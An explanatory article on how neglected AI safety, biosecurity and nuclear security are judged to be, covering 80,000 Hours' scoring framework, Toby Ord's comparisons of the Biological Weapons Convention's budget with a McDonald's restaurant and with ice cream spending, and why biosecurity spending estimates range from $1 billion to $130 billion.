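# How neglected are AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear security? The published estimates and how they changed

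## What a neglectedness estimate measures

A problem counts as neglected when few people or dollars go to it compared with its importance. Since the 2010s a handful of organisations have published estimates of how neglected various global risks are, and donors and career advisers have used them to choose between causes. Most of these comparisons include AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear security. AI safety is work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. Biosecurity is work against dangerous outbreaks, and the charity evaluator GiveWell includes in it natural pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and research that could be used to cause harm. Nuclear security in this literature means work to make nuclear war less likely or less destructive. Elsewhere the term often has a narrower meaning, the guarding of nuclear materials.

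Most of the estimates come from four sources. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, and it rates global problems in its "problem profiles" to inform that advice. Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about risks to humanity's survival. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity, and writes research reports for them and other donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes grants that are part of the spending others try to estimate.

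These publishers do not work independently of one another. 80,000 Hours credits Coefficient Giving with the first version of the framework it uses, and has named Ord among its outside advisers. Similar figures from two of them are therefore weaker evidence than similar figures from unconnected publishers would be.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists importance, neglectedness and tractability as the three criteria his organisation, now Coefficient Giving, uses to pick causes. 80,000 Hours calls them scale, neglectedness and solvability. Its introductory guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, phrases them as questions about how many people the problem affects and how badly, how many people and resources already go to it, and how easy progress would be.

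The quantitative version, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, starts from the quantity a donor actually wants, the good done by one extra dollar, and splits it into three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved. Solvability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and 80,000 Hours usually asks about a doubling. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases existing resources. Multiplying the three cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves good done per extra dollar. The same formula works for people, with an extra year of labour in place of the dollar.

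Neglectedness, strictly defined, is one divided by the total resources already spent on a problem. In a hypothetical example, solving a problem completely would be worth a million years of healthy life, and doubling the resources spent on it would solve 1% of it. If the world spends $10 million a year on the problem, an extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, which solves about 0.01% of the problem and yields 100 healthy years. If the world already spends $1 billion a year, the same $100,000 is a 0.01% increase and yields one healthy year.

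We should expect this pattern because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money buys less, though how fast returns fall is disputed. 80,000 Hours adds that a small budget is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. Its example is ageing research, a field that is small partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

80,000 Hours' early list, *Which cause is most effective?*, used ratings whose units did not cancel. It scored causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", and warned that the numbers corresponded to no scale. AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons shared one entry, global catastrophic risks, so the list could not be used to rank the three fields against each other. That entry was rated 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. The main evidence for the 5 was that top foundations spent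 only 0.1% of their resources on such risks.

By 2016 80,000 Hours had moved to scores in which a two-point increase meant a tenfold increase. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a summary of that year's list, reports that AI risk ranked first of ten areas and was rated more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which ranked last. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* explains that a rewrite in February 2017 gave solvability its present definition. Solvability had previously been a qualitative rating, so it could not be multiplied exactly by the other two factors. The post credits Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in particular for help with the design.

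### The scoring table

80,000 Hours uses the following table to convert resources into a neglectedness score. It labels the column a "crowdedness score", although a higher number means a less crowded field.

| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
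| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

Each tenfold rise in spending lowers a field's neglectedness score by two points. For amounts between the table's rows, the score is 22 minus twice the base-10 logarithm of annual spending in dollars, so $30 million gives about 7. The scores for scale, from 0 to 16, and solvability, from 0 to 8, are also logarithmic, so 80,000 Hours can add the three scores instead of multiplying the three ratios in the formula.

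In one example in the framework article, 80,000 Hours gives a field with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff a score of 4, but the score in the table is 2. The example is almost certainly a mistake, because the steps in the table are regular and 4 is the score for $1 billion. Unless 80,000 Hours has searched thoroughly, it assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem, which in practice caps most scores at 10.

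The AI scores are still available in a 2017 profile by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. It gives 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness (based on $10 million in annual funding) and 4 out of 8 for solvability, for a total of 27. Such a total corresponds to an estimate of how much one more worker would achieve. For example, a problem might score 16 for scale (solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10%), 8 for neglectedness (100 staff) and 4 for solvability (doubling the staff would solve 1% of it). One more worker would increase the staff by 1%, solving 0.01% of the problem and cutting the risk by 0.001%. 80,000 Hours lists this figure for a total of 28, but advises readers not to rely on the absolute numbers.

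Published versions of this score differ. Rachel Sadoff's critique of the ranking, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, quotes a neglectedness score of 7 out of 10 from a 2018 evaluation. A 7 in the table would correspond to about $32 million a year, but Sadoff also quotes a total of $9 million.

The later 80,000 Hours profiles of biosecurity and nuclear security give dollar figures but no scores. Both put quality-adjusted spending at around $1 billion a year, which corresponds to a neglectedness score of 4. AI scored 8 in 2017, and the four-point gap represents a hundredfold difference in resources. 80,000 Hours has "a reasonable level of confidence" that one problem is better to work on than another once their total scores differ by four points, and it treats a gap of three or less as a close call.

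### From a budget to a rating

Making a neglectedness estimate involves four steps, some of which may go unstated. Estimators decide what counts as part of the field, add up the money or people in it, discount the total according to how well it targets the risk, and convert the result into a score or a phrase. Deciding what counts and choosing the discount require the most judgement, and most disagreements between published figures come from those two steps.

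A neglectedness estimate depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones. "Combating malaria" will look better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by redefining the problem. The spending estimate and the scale score must also cover the same problem. An analyst who counts all spending on infectious disease, but scores scale only for pandemics that could end civilisation, is comparing the budget for one problem with the importance of another. Founders Pledge argues that the worst biological catastrophes are disproportionately neglected even compared with other pandemics, and total spending on pandemic preparedness can't test that claim.

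The boundaries of a problem can also change. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours made nuclear weapons part of the larger problem of great power conflict, so a total for nuclear work alone no longer matches any separate entry on that list.

It is harder to decide whether to count people who reduce a risk by accident or while pursuing something else. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. For example, much of the progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research rather than from the few institutes that study ageing itself. 80,000 Hours tried to count both direct and indirect effort before 2017, but gave up on indirect effort because it was impractical to measure. It now counts only work intended to solve the problem.

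Leaving out indirect effort makes a field look more neglected than it is, and 80,000 Hours relies on its solvability score to correct for this. Suppose a problem receives $10 million in direct spending and $90 million in equally useful indirect spending. Counting only the direct spending makes the field look ten times as neglected. But doubling direct spending raises the true total by only 10%, so it solves roughly a tenth as much of the problem as doubling all spending would. The lower solvability score therefore roughly offsets the higher neglectedness score. A donor who compares fields by neglectedness alone, as people often do, doesn't get this correction.

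A field's neglectedness score can depend on whether you count money or people. 80,000 Hours' scoring table equates one full-time worker with $100,000 a year, so a field with highly paid specialists or costly equipment will look more crowded by its budget than by its headcount. 80,000 Hours tells users to take whichever column gives the lowest score, since that column will capture most of the resources. Many published estimates count only money or only people. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also by 80,000 Hours, gives a figure of about 1,000 people for AI alignment and control, which scores 6 on the staff column. Converting that figure to dollars requires assuming a cost per person.

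**Adjusting for quality.** Gross spending is all the money inside the boundary. Quality-adjusted spending is that total multiplied by a share, generally a rough guess, for how far the money reduces the risk in question. Some adjustment of this kind is hard to avoid with government budgets, because a health or defence programme may serve many purposes and reduce the catastrophic risk only a little. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis puts gross spending in the billions and reduces it to about $1 billion with a "guesstimated" adjustment.

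How much the guess matters is easiest to see with an invented field that has $10 billion a year in gross spending.

| Share judged to reduce the risk | Quality-adjusted spending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | $10 billion | 2 |
| 50% | $5 billion | 2.6 |
| 10% | $1 billion | 4 |
| 1% | $100 million | 6 |

With a 10% share, the field counts as a $1 billion field and scores 4. Two analysts who agree on every budget line but put the share at 1% and 50% will give scores 3.4 points apart, which represents a fiftyfold difference in neglectedness. That is nearly as large as the four-point gap 80,000 Hours looks for before it prefers one problem to another. Auditing the budgets would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how much good a vaccine stockpile or an arms-control office does against the worst case.

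The adjustment also assumes that the next dollar will be fully on target. If it is, discounting existing money to 10% makes the field ten times as neglected. If the next dollar goes into the same mix as existing money, it too is worth ten cents, so the discount cancels out of the ratio and the gross figure is correct. A donor who can pick a well-aimed project may fairly use the adjusted total, but someone deciding whether to enlarge a government programme as it stands should use the gross figure. 80,000 Hours accepts weighted totals provided the user applies the same weights when judging solvability.

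A third total counts only philanthropic spending, the money from foundations and private donors, which can be a tiny part of the whole. Benjamin Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* gives $6–10 billion a year in philanthropy for climate change, against about $1.6 trillion in finance of all kinds. 80,000 Hours' profile *Nuclear weapons* gives about $1 billion in quality-adjusted spending and about $30 million in philanthropy, which would score 4 and 7 respectively for neglectedness.

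Philanthropic totals help identify work that governments will not pay for, such as lobbying them, and 80,000 Hours infers from the $30 million that good opportunities probably remain. But a low philanthropic total may equally mean that the state already does most of what is needed. Readers learn very little from comparing one field's philanthropic total with another's gross total, an easy mistake when both are labelled "spending".

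80,000 Hours has stopped publishing numerical scores. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, its website director said this was because the back-of-the-envelope calculations had not really driven the organisation's views and the numbers looked more precise than they were. She wrote that the three factors still substantially shape the ranking, but staff discussion and surveys of advisers also influence it, and one person makes the final decision.

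Phrases replaced the scores. In the forum post *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a user trying to work out why some problems ranked above others found AI described as "somewhat neglected" and nuclear security as "not very neglected". Lewis's profile also describes biosecurity as "somewhat neglected". A phrase avoids false precision but hides the size of a gap. AI and biosecurity now share a description, so readers need the underlying spending figures to tell whether the two are equal or differ by a factor of a hundred.

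## Toby Ord's comparison of the Biological Weapons Convention with a McDonald's restaurant

Ord wrote that the Biological Weapons Convention has a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The convention came into force in 1975 and prohibits its 189 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using biological weapons. Its Implementation Support Unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva, supports the members' meetings, handles their annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and encourages other states to join.

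Unlike the treaty against chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention has no international organisation to implement it. Member states pay for all of its support unit, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The money then came through the budget for the treaty's annual meetings, according to South Africa's *Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit* (2011). The budget in Ord's comparison therefore mostly covers a few salaries and the cost of meetings.

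### The figures and where they come from

In the introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that he was "ruthless" in cutting technical detail and qualifications from the main text, and he sends readers who want them to the endnotes. The figures usually attributed to the endnote for this comparison are about $1.4 million a year for the Convention and about $2.8 million for an average restaurant. Both are secondhand, and it is unclear whether the $2.8 million is the restaurant's revenue or its running costs, which would be the fairer match for a treaty's budget. The comparison holds either way, because a restaurant with $2.8 million in sales would have to keep more than half of that as profit before its costs fell below $1.4 million.

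Gregory Lewis made the same comparison in 2020, in the biosecurity profile for 80,000 Hours. He wrote that the Convention had around three full-time staff and "a budget less than the typical McDonalds". He gave no dollar figure for the Convention or the restaurant. Lewis and Ord both worked at Oxford, and Lewis cites *The Precipice* elsewhere in the profile, so his version probably doesn't independently confirm Ord's.

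The Convention's financial problems were public well before either of them wrote. On 21 March 2017 the ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's three depositary states, wrote to the other members about unpaid contributions. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) quotes their warning that the available money would cover the unit's staff contracts only until the end of April. A follow-up later that month, *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017), reported that the situation had improved somewhat, after a real risk that the three-person unit would close. Late payment and non-payment still constrained the treaty at the end of 2017, according to *Chemical and biological security threats*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

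Lewis adds that members could hold their 2017 meeting only because some states had overpaid, and that they cut the 2018 meeting short by a day for lack of funds. He also points to a public "pitch" asking Bill Gates to cover the shortfall.

These are tiny sums for governments. Even the higher 2024 budget, split equally, would come to about $11,000 per member. Actual contributions are not equal, but few states can have fallen behind because they couldn't afford to pay. Low priority and slow paperwork are more likely reasons. The arrears are arguably better evidence of neglect than the size of the budget, since these states had already agreed to pay.

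### Whether the comparison still holds

The Convention's resources have grown a little since 2020. The unit had three full-time staff when it opened in August 2007 and about three when Lewis wrote. In 2022 the treaty's Ninth Review Conference, one of the large meetings members hold roughly every five years, decided to add a fourth. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a booklet with membership figures from September 2024, gives the annual budget as "just over USD 2.1 million", about 50% more than the $1.4 million in Ord's comparison, before adjusting for inflation.

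The Convention's budget is still below $2.8 million, the older figure for an average McDonald's restaurant. If that figure is for running costs, the comparison still holds, but by a smaller margin. If it is for sales, the comparison holds as long as the restaurant's running costs exceed three quarters of its sales. Prices have risen since, so the average restaurant in 2026 almost certainly has a larger budget than the one Ord had in mind. The Convention's budget would have to grow by another third from its 2024 level to reach even $2.8 million, and its members have not yet agreed on the new activities that might require such an increase.

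The core budget also leaves out some of the money that supports the treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists projects funded by voluntary contributions, including help for national officials and preparations for the next Review Conference. The European Union paid for a regional workshop in Qatar in 2024 and a fellowship programme for young scientists. The Global Partnership, a group of donor governments, is funding a four-year project in Africa. An estimate of what the world spends on the Convention, rather than just on its secretariat and meetings, would include these projects and each member's spending on enforcing the ban at home.

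### What the comparison measures

Ord's comparison covers only the Biological Weapons Convention's central budget. Lewis put planned biosecurity spending by the US government alone at around $3 billion for 2019, roughly 2,000 times the Convention's budget. Both figures can be correct because they cover different spending. The 80,000 Hours scoring formula would give widely different ratings depending on which figure was treated as spending for the whole field.

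| What counts as the field | Annual spending | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention's budget in Ord's comparison | $1.4 million | 9.7 |
| The Convention's budget in 2024 | $2.1 million | 9.4 |
| Lewis's quality-adjusted total for biosecurity | $1 billion | 4.0 |
| Planned US biosecurity spending in 2019 | $3 billion | 3.0 |

Lewis uses the restaurant comparison only to illustrate one shortcoming that looks fixable. By his estimate, a reader who took it as a description of biosecurity as a whole would rate the field nearly six points too high, well over the four-point gap that 80,000 Hours looks for.

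Others have extended Ord's comparison too far. One later version is that the international institutions for every global catastrophic risk except climate change either don't exist or have budgets similar to that of a McDonald's. That is wrong for nuclear risk, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own inspectors and a far larger budget.

The comparison is evidence of neglect, because states regard biological weapons as serious enough to ban outright but have given the body that looks after the ban only four staff. Even David Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks Ord greatly overstates biological risk, largely agrees with this part of the book. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he accepts that the Convention has a "minuscule staff" and no effective way to monitor or enforce compliance. But he objects that weak governance does little to support Ord's estimate of a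 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. That seems right, because a small budget doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Whether more money would fix the treaty

An extra $1 million would increase the Convention's $2.1 million budget by almost half. Few causes could score better on the neglectedness formula alone, but how much the money would achieve depends on what limits the treaty's effectiveness.

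Some of the Convention's problems do come from a lack of money. A modest reserve would have kept the staff contracts secure in 2017 and prevented the loss of a day in 2018. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, names strengthening the Convention as one of two immediate priorities in biosecurity and calls adding to its "meager resources" a critical part of that. A fifth employee could also help chase missing annual reports. When Lewis wrote, fewer than half of the members had submitted one in the previous three years, and 57 had never done so. The unit has since introduced an electronic system for submitting them, and by its count a record 113 members have now reported in a single year. It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the unit's work.

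The reports are states' own declarations, though, and the Convention has no inspectors to check them. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's "critical weakness". Intent matters because the treaty bans any biological material that a state holds without a permitted purpose, or in types and quantities that don't fit that purpose. The same pathogen may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme, so finding it proves little. The support unit also notes that biological weapons are easier to develop and conceal than other weapons of mass destruction.

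After signing the Convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, which by Lewis's account spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Even a secretariat several times larger would have had little chance of exposing it without the right to enter laboratories.

From January 1995 to July 2001, the Convention's members negotiated a verification protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities to an international body. That body would make routine visits to declared sites and could inspect suspect ones at short notice or on challenge, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The talks collapsed that year. The protocol would have required an organisation with a much larger budget, so the Convention's budget is small partly because states are deadlocked and have never agreed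 on anything expensive for it to do.

The convention's members are still negotiating how to strengthen it. The 2022 Review Conference set up a working group for this purpose and urged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that target. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes verification as perhaps the most contentious issue in the treaty for 25 years. Members do broadly agree to create another working group on compliance and verification in 2027. Even if the current talks succeed, they would therefore lead to more talks about verification, and inspections are some way off at best.

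Progress is slow because the group works by consensus, so any member can block a step. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but that agreement binds nobody unless members adopt the whole document. The parts still in dispute included the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting and the treatment of economic sanctions. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, although the United States also held out on several points in August. Italy's ambassador warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

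In 2018 members lost a day of their annual meeting because they couldn't pay for it, a problem that extra funding would have solved. More money would not have helped at the December 2025 meeting, where members had three days in Geneva but could not adopt a programme of work (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). The working group used some of the idle time for its own negotiations.

Even giving the treaty money can require negotiation. Delegates want a new fund to help members with peaceful uses of biology and with preparedness. In August 2026 the United States objected to text that would let the fund accept money from sources other than member states. Every other delegation that spoke about this that day wanted a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Private donors still have options, because voluntary money already reaches the Convention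 through separate projects. But the size of the core budget is a poor guide to how much outside money the treaty could absorb.

Guthrie argues that biological weapons have spread less widely than many commentators feared, and gives the Convention a major part of the credit. If he is right, most of its effect comes from the ban and the stigma of breaking it, which cost almost nothing to maintain. A few million dollars from a donor would probably buy steadier administration and better reporting. Verification depends on governments changing their positions, which a larger secretariat budget is unlikely to achieve.

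### The ice cream comparison

Ord's other comparison covers a much wider range of spending. In *The Precipice* he writes that people spend more on ice cream than humanity spends to stop its own technologies from destroying it. The wording varies elsewhere. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports it as a claim about all spending to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Ord compared spending on ice cream with spending on "securing our long-term potential", which could also cover natural risks such as asteroids.

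Spending on ice cream is fairly easy to check. IMARC's *Ice Cream Market Size, Share, Trends and Forecast*, a report from a market-research firm, values the global market at $80.9 billion in 2025. There is no agreed total for spending on preventing the end of civilisation, because governments don't list it separately in their budgets. The quality-adjusted figures from 80,000 Hours are about $1 billion each for biosecurity and nuclear security. Adding Lewis's 2020 figure of tens of millions a year for AI safety brings the total for the three fields to a little over $2 billion. The ice cream market is nearly 40 times as large, so it doesn't affect the result that the figures come from different years.

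Counting gross spending can reverse the answer. The broadest published total for biosecurity alone, about $130 billion, is larger than the ice cream market. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence prevents war could also count the cost of nuclear arsenals. Ord clearly means spending aimed at the worst outcomes, and on that reading he is almost certainly correct, but the claim needs to state that restriction.

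It also compares two different kinds of purchase. Ice cream benefits the people who buy it, while protection against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, including people not yet born, whether or not they paid for it. Lewis points out that, according to standard economic theory, markets and political systems will supply too little of such a good. The ice cream total is a useful sign of what the world could afford. IMARC expects the ice cream market to grow by about $25 billion by 2034, more than ten times the narrow total for all three fields.

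For AI safety, the ice cream comparison is true but of little use to a donor. If spending in 2020 was $50 million, it was less than a thousandth of the current ice cream market. If it had since grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it would be only about 6% of that market, and Ord's sentence would still be true. The same growth would lower AI safety's neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale by four points.

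## Estimates of biosecurity spending, from $1 billion to $130 billion

Published estimates of annual biosecurity spending range from about $1 billion to about $130 billion, and 80,000 Hours' current profile of the field, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, includes both figures. It opens with the larger one, which covers preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks worldwide. A footnote repeats Gregory Lewis's estimate of about $1 billion for reducing global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), which are biological events bad enough to threaten civilisation. On the 80,000 Hours scoring table, the larger figure gives biosecurity the lowest possible score for neglectedness and the smaller one gives it a 4.

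Several other totals fall between these two or below them. The scores here come from the same table.

| What the figure counts | Year | Annual amount | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak prevention and response worldwide | 2024 | $130 billion | 0 |
| US biodefence | 2026 | $27 billion | 1.1 |
| US biodefence | 2019 | $17 billion | 1.5 |
| US federal biosecurity | 2012 | $6 billion | 2.4 |
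| US biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | 2019 | $3.2 billion | 3.0 |
| All work, weighted by how far it reduces GCBRs | 2020 | $1 billion | 4.0 |
| Foundation grants for biosecurity in general | 2024 | $1 billion | 4.0 |
| Foundation grants aimed at the worst pandemics | 2024 | $40 million | 6.8 |

Two of the rows show $1 billion by coincidence. One is Lewis's discounted total for spending from all sources, and the other is an undiscounted total for foundations alone.

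### Lewis's $1 billion

Lewis's figure dates from 2020, when his report for 80,000 Hours replaced a biosecurity profile from 2016. He did not carry over a spending total from the older profile.

Lewis discounts heavily because he sets a high bar for what threatens civilisation, roughly the death of 10% of humanity. Much government and foundation spending on biological threats goes to problems that fall short of that. In a worst-case model, for example, antimicrobial resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years and cuts world output by 2% to 3.5%. Lewis considers that a disaster but not a GCBR, since humanity lived through most of its history without antibiotics. He is also unimpressed by the billions spent on developing and stockpiling anthrax vaccines. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so a stockpile protects a city under attack but does little about a global pandemic.

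He does not dismiss this money entirely, because programmes built for ordinary outbreaks can still help against the worst ones. Disease surveillance can detect large and small outbreaks, and efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons can prevent large and small attacks. Conventional planners also have reason to worry about extreme pandemics, because these would kill enormous numbers of people now living.

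Lewis pictures each existing programme as an arrow whose length is the money it receives and whose direction shows how well its aims match the reduction of GCBRs. Quality-adjusted spending is the total distance the arrows cover in the direction of reducing GCBRs. A $100 million programme pointing exactly in that direction would count in full, one at 60 degrees to it would count as $50 million, and one at right angles would count for nothing.

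Lewis never assigns any angles, though, and doesn't explain in his text or footnotes how he arrived at $1 billion, so the figure is hard to update. It implies that at most 31% of spending is on target when compared with the $3.2 billion he counts for the United States alone. The share falls to 6% of the $17 billion that 80,000 Hours now gives for US biodefence in the same year, and to less than 1% of $130 billion worldwide. If 31% were right for the US biodefence budget of 2026, the useful part of that budget alone would be more than $8 billion and biosecurity would score about 2. If the money Lewis left out does nothing against the worst pandemics, $1 billion may still be about right. 80,000 Hours has not published a new quality-adjusted total.

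The figure also departs from 80,000 Hours' 2017 rule against counting indirect effort. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the $1 billion comes from work that is not explicitly aimed at GCBRs but is unusually useful for reducing them. Under the 2017 rule, less than half of the $1 billion would count, and biosecurity would score above 4.6. Lewis's figure is therefore a broader count than an AI safety total that includes only deliberate safety work, and the two are not directly comparable.

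The right size for the discount is partly a scientific question. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, sees much overlap between ordinary and catastrophic outbreaks. In remarks that Lewis quotes, he argues that a natural catastrophe would come from the "frothy ocean" of everyday infectious disease, and that the world would fight it with the same hospitals, vaccines and diagnostic tests. If he is right, spending on general preparedness needs only a small discount. Inglesby makes an exception for activities such as the Biological Weapons Convention and codes of conduct for scientists, which are not everyday public health work.

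Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the best protection against engineered pandemics to come from physics and engineering, because biological tools may be able to defeat any biological countermeasure. A person who can design a virus may be able to design it to evade a vaccine, but a good respirator blocks airborne particles whatever their genetic sequence. If Esvelt is right, a budget dominated by vaccines and drugs should be discounted much more heavily, because it would protect far less against an engineered pathogen than against a natural one.

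Lewis has another argument for neglect that doesn't depend on the total. If a field had all the money it needed, its best remaining projects would be mediocre. He cites a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on "One Health" programmes, which treat human and animal health together, would make pandemics 20% less likely and earn a return of 14% to 49%. Lewis thinks this is optimistic. He calculates that the programmes would just break even if they made pandemics 10% less likely, and he suspects the true figure is between 10% and 20%. The return would still be respectable, but the estimate is for pandemics in general and provides little evidence about those that could threaten civilisation.

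### Two figures for US spending in 2019

Lewis put planned US biosecurity spending for 2019 at around $3 billion, while 80,000 Hours now gives an estimate of $17 billion for US biodefence in the same year. The biodefence figure is larger even though biodefence is the narrowest term in Lewis's usage, mainly concerning deliberate attacks. Lewis uses biosecurity to include accidents and natural outbreaks as well, and health security to cover anything that can threaten public health.

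Lewis built his figure from a $14 billion US health security budget. He counted two of its categories, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, at $1.6 billion each, or about 23% of the budget together. The other $11 billion or so was for chemical and nuclear threats to health and for general preparedness. He thought some of the "Multi-hazard and preparedness" category was probably relevant to biological risks, but he left it out. He was confident only that US spending ran into the billions on any reasonable definition.

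The $17 billion figure probably comes from the Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute in Washington. 80,000 Hours recommends the Council's *Biodefense budget breakdown* as the most up-to-date analysis it has seen. The Council counts spending by the Defense Department as well as by health agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

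General preparedness is the most obvious explanation for the gap, but it can't explain all of it. The entire $14 billion health security budget, including its chemical and nuclear parts, is less than $17 billion, so at least $3 billion must come from programmes, or shares of programmes, that it did not include. NIH medical research and military programmes are plausible sources, since much of this work also serves ordinary medicine or protects troops, which makes it hard to classify.

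Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, a short investigation that also appeared as GiveWell's *Biosecurity* in January 2014, gives an older estimate with yet another scope. It put US federal spending on "various aspects of biosecurity" at nearly $6 billion in 2012. Almost all of the variation between the US estimates of $6 billion for 2012, $3 billion for 2019 and $27 billion for 2026 comes from differences in what the estimators counted, rather than changes in spending.

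The estimates of $3.2 billion and $17 billion for 2019 differ by only about one and a half points on the neglectedness score, a close call by 80,000 Hours' standard. A donor's view of how much this money helps against the worst pandemics can easily change the score by more than that.

### The worldwide estimate of $130 billion

The $130 billion estimate, the largest total in common use, comes from a survey that a contractor for Coefficient Giving published in 2024. The contractor spent about 40 hours on it. About 34 hours went into finding out what foundations give, and another three into how they divide the money between areas. The figures for governments and the world as a whole, including the $130 billion, took the remaining three or so hours. The contractor called the survey "scrappily put together". Using their own definition of biosecurity, the contractor was about 70% confident that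 the figures were right to within a factor of two or three. That range widened to a factor of about five after allowing for doubt about the definition.

The survey's definition covered anything that prevents disease outbreaks or limits their effects, including work on influenza, COVID-19, antimicrobial resistance and how pathogens cause disease. Lewis does not count antimicrobial resistance as a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), so the survey and his report use different definitions even before either applies a discount.

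The contractor estimated government spending from worldwide health spending, about $10 trillion a year, rather than by adding up national budgets. Based on biosecurity budgets in the United States and the United Kingdom, the contractor estimated that about 1.5% of health spending goes to biosecurity, then lowered this to 1% because most countries spend proportionately less than those two. That gives $100 billion for governments. Foundations add about $1 billion. The remaining $29 billion or so covers companies, universities and public-private partnerships, and is the least well-supported part of the estimate.

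### The five-year budget error

The 1.5% share depended partly on the contractor's estimate that the US government spent $88.2 billion a year, which was far too high. A reader checked the White House source and found that the $88.2 billion was a Biden administration request for funding "available over five years", rather than an amount Congress had approved. Spread evenly, that is about $17.6 billion a year. The reader suggested using the Council on Strategic Risks' count of actual programmes instead, and the contractor adopted its figure of $24.3 billion for 2023.

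The correction reduced the apparent US share of the $100 billion spent by all governments from about 90% ($88.2 billion) to about 25% ($24.3 billion). The contractor had concluded that US policy was the clearest way to move large sums into biosecurity, and removed that sentence on 23 April 2024. The reader thought the mistake mattered because specialists in catastrophic biological risk already concentrate on the United States and the United Kingdom, and a 90% share would have encouraged them to keep neglecting other countries.

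The error also affected the $100 billion estimate, because the contractor had used the wrong US figure to estimate what share of health spending goes to biosecurity. The contractor acknowledged this, described $100 billion as effectively an upper bound and wrote that the true figure could be half as much. But the headline total stayed at $130 billion, and 80,000 Hours still cites it in its profile summary without mentioning the correction.

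The contractor's other assumptions allow a rough correction. The contractor assumed that the United States accounts for about a third of government health spending worldwide, and that other countries devote about half as large a share of that spending to biosecurity. On those assumptions, the rest of the world spends about as much on biosecurity as the United States does. If the United States spends $24.3 billion, all governments together would spend about $49 billion, and the worldwide total would fall to about $80 billion. The US share of government spending would be half, not the reader's 25%. The reader had suspected that 25% was too low and that $100 billion was too high.

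Correcting the estimate barely changes the neglectedness score, which is close to zero at either $80 billion or $130 billion. The correction matters more for deciding which governments to lobby.

### What foundations give

The survey's figures for foundations are based on much more work. The contractor searched the web for terms such as "bioterrorism" or "disease surveillance" combined with words such as "grant" and "foundation", then made a low and a high estimate of annual giving for each of more than 100 foundations that came up. The low estimates added up to about $780 million and the high ones to $1.6 billion. After checking the totals against total health philanthropy, the contractor settled on about $1 billion, with 70% confidence that the true figure was between $500 million and $2 billion.

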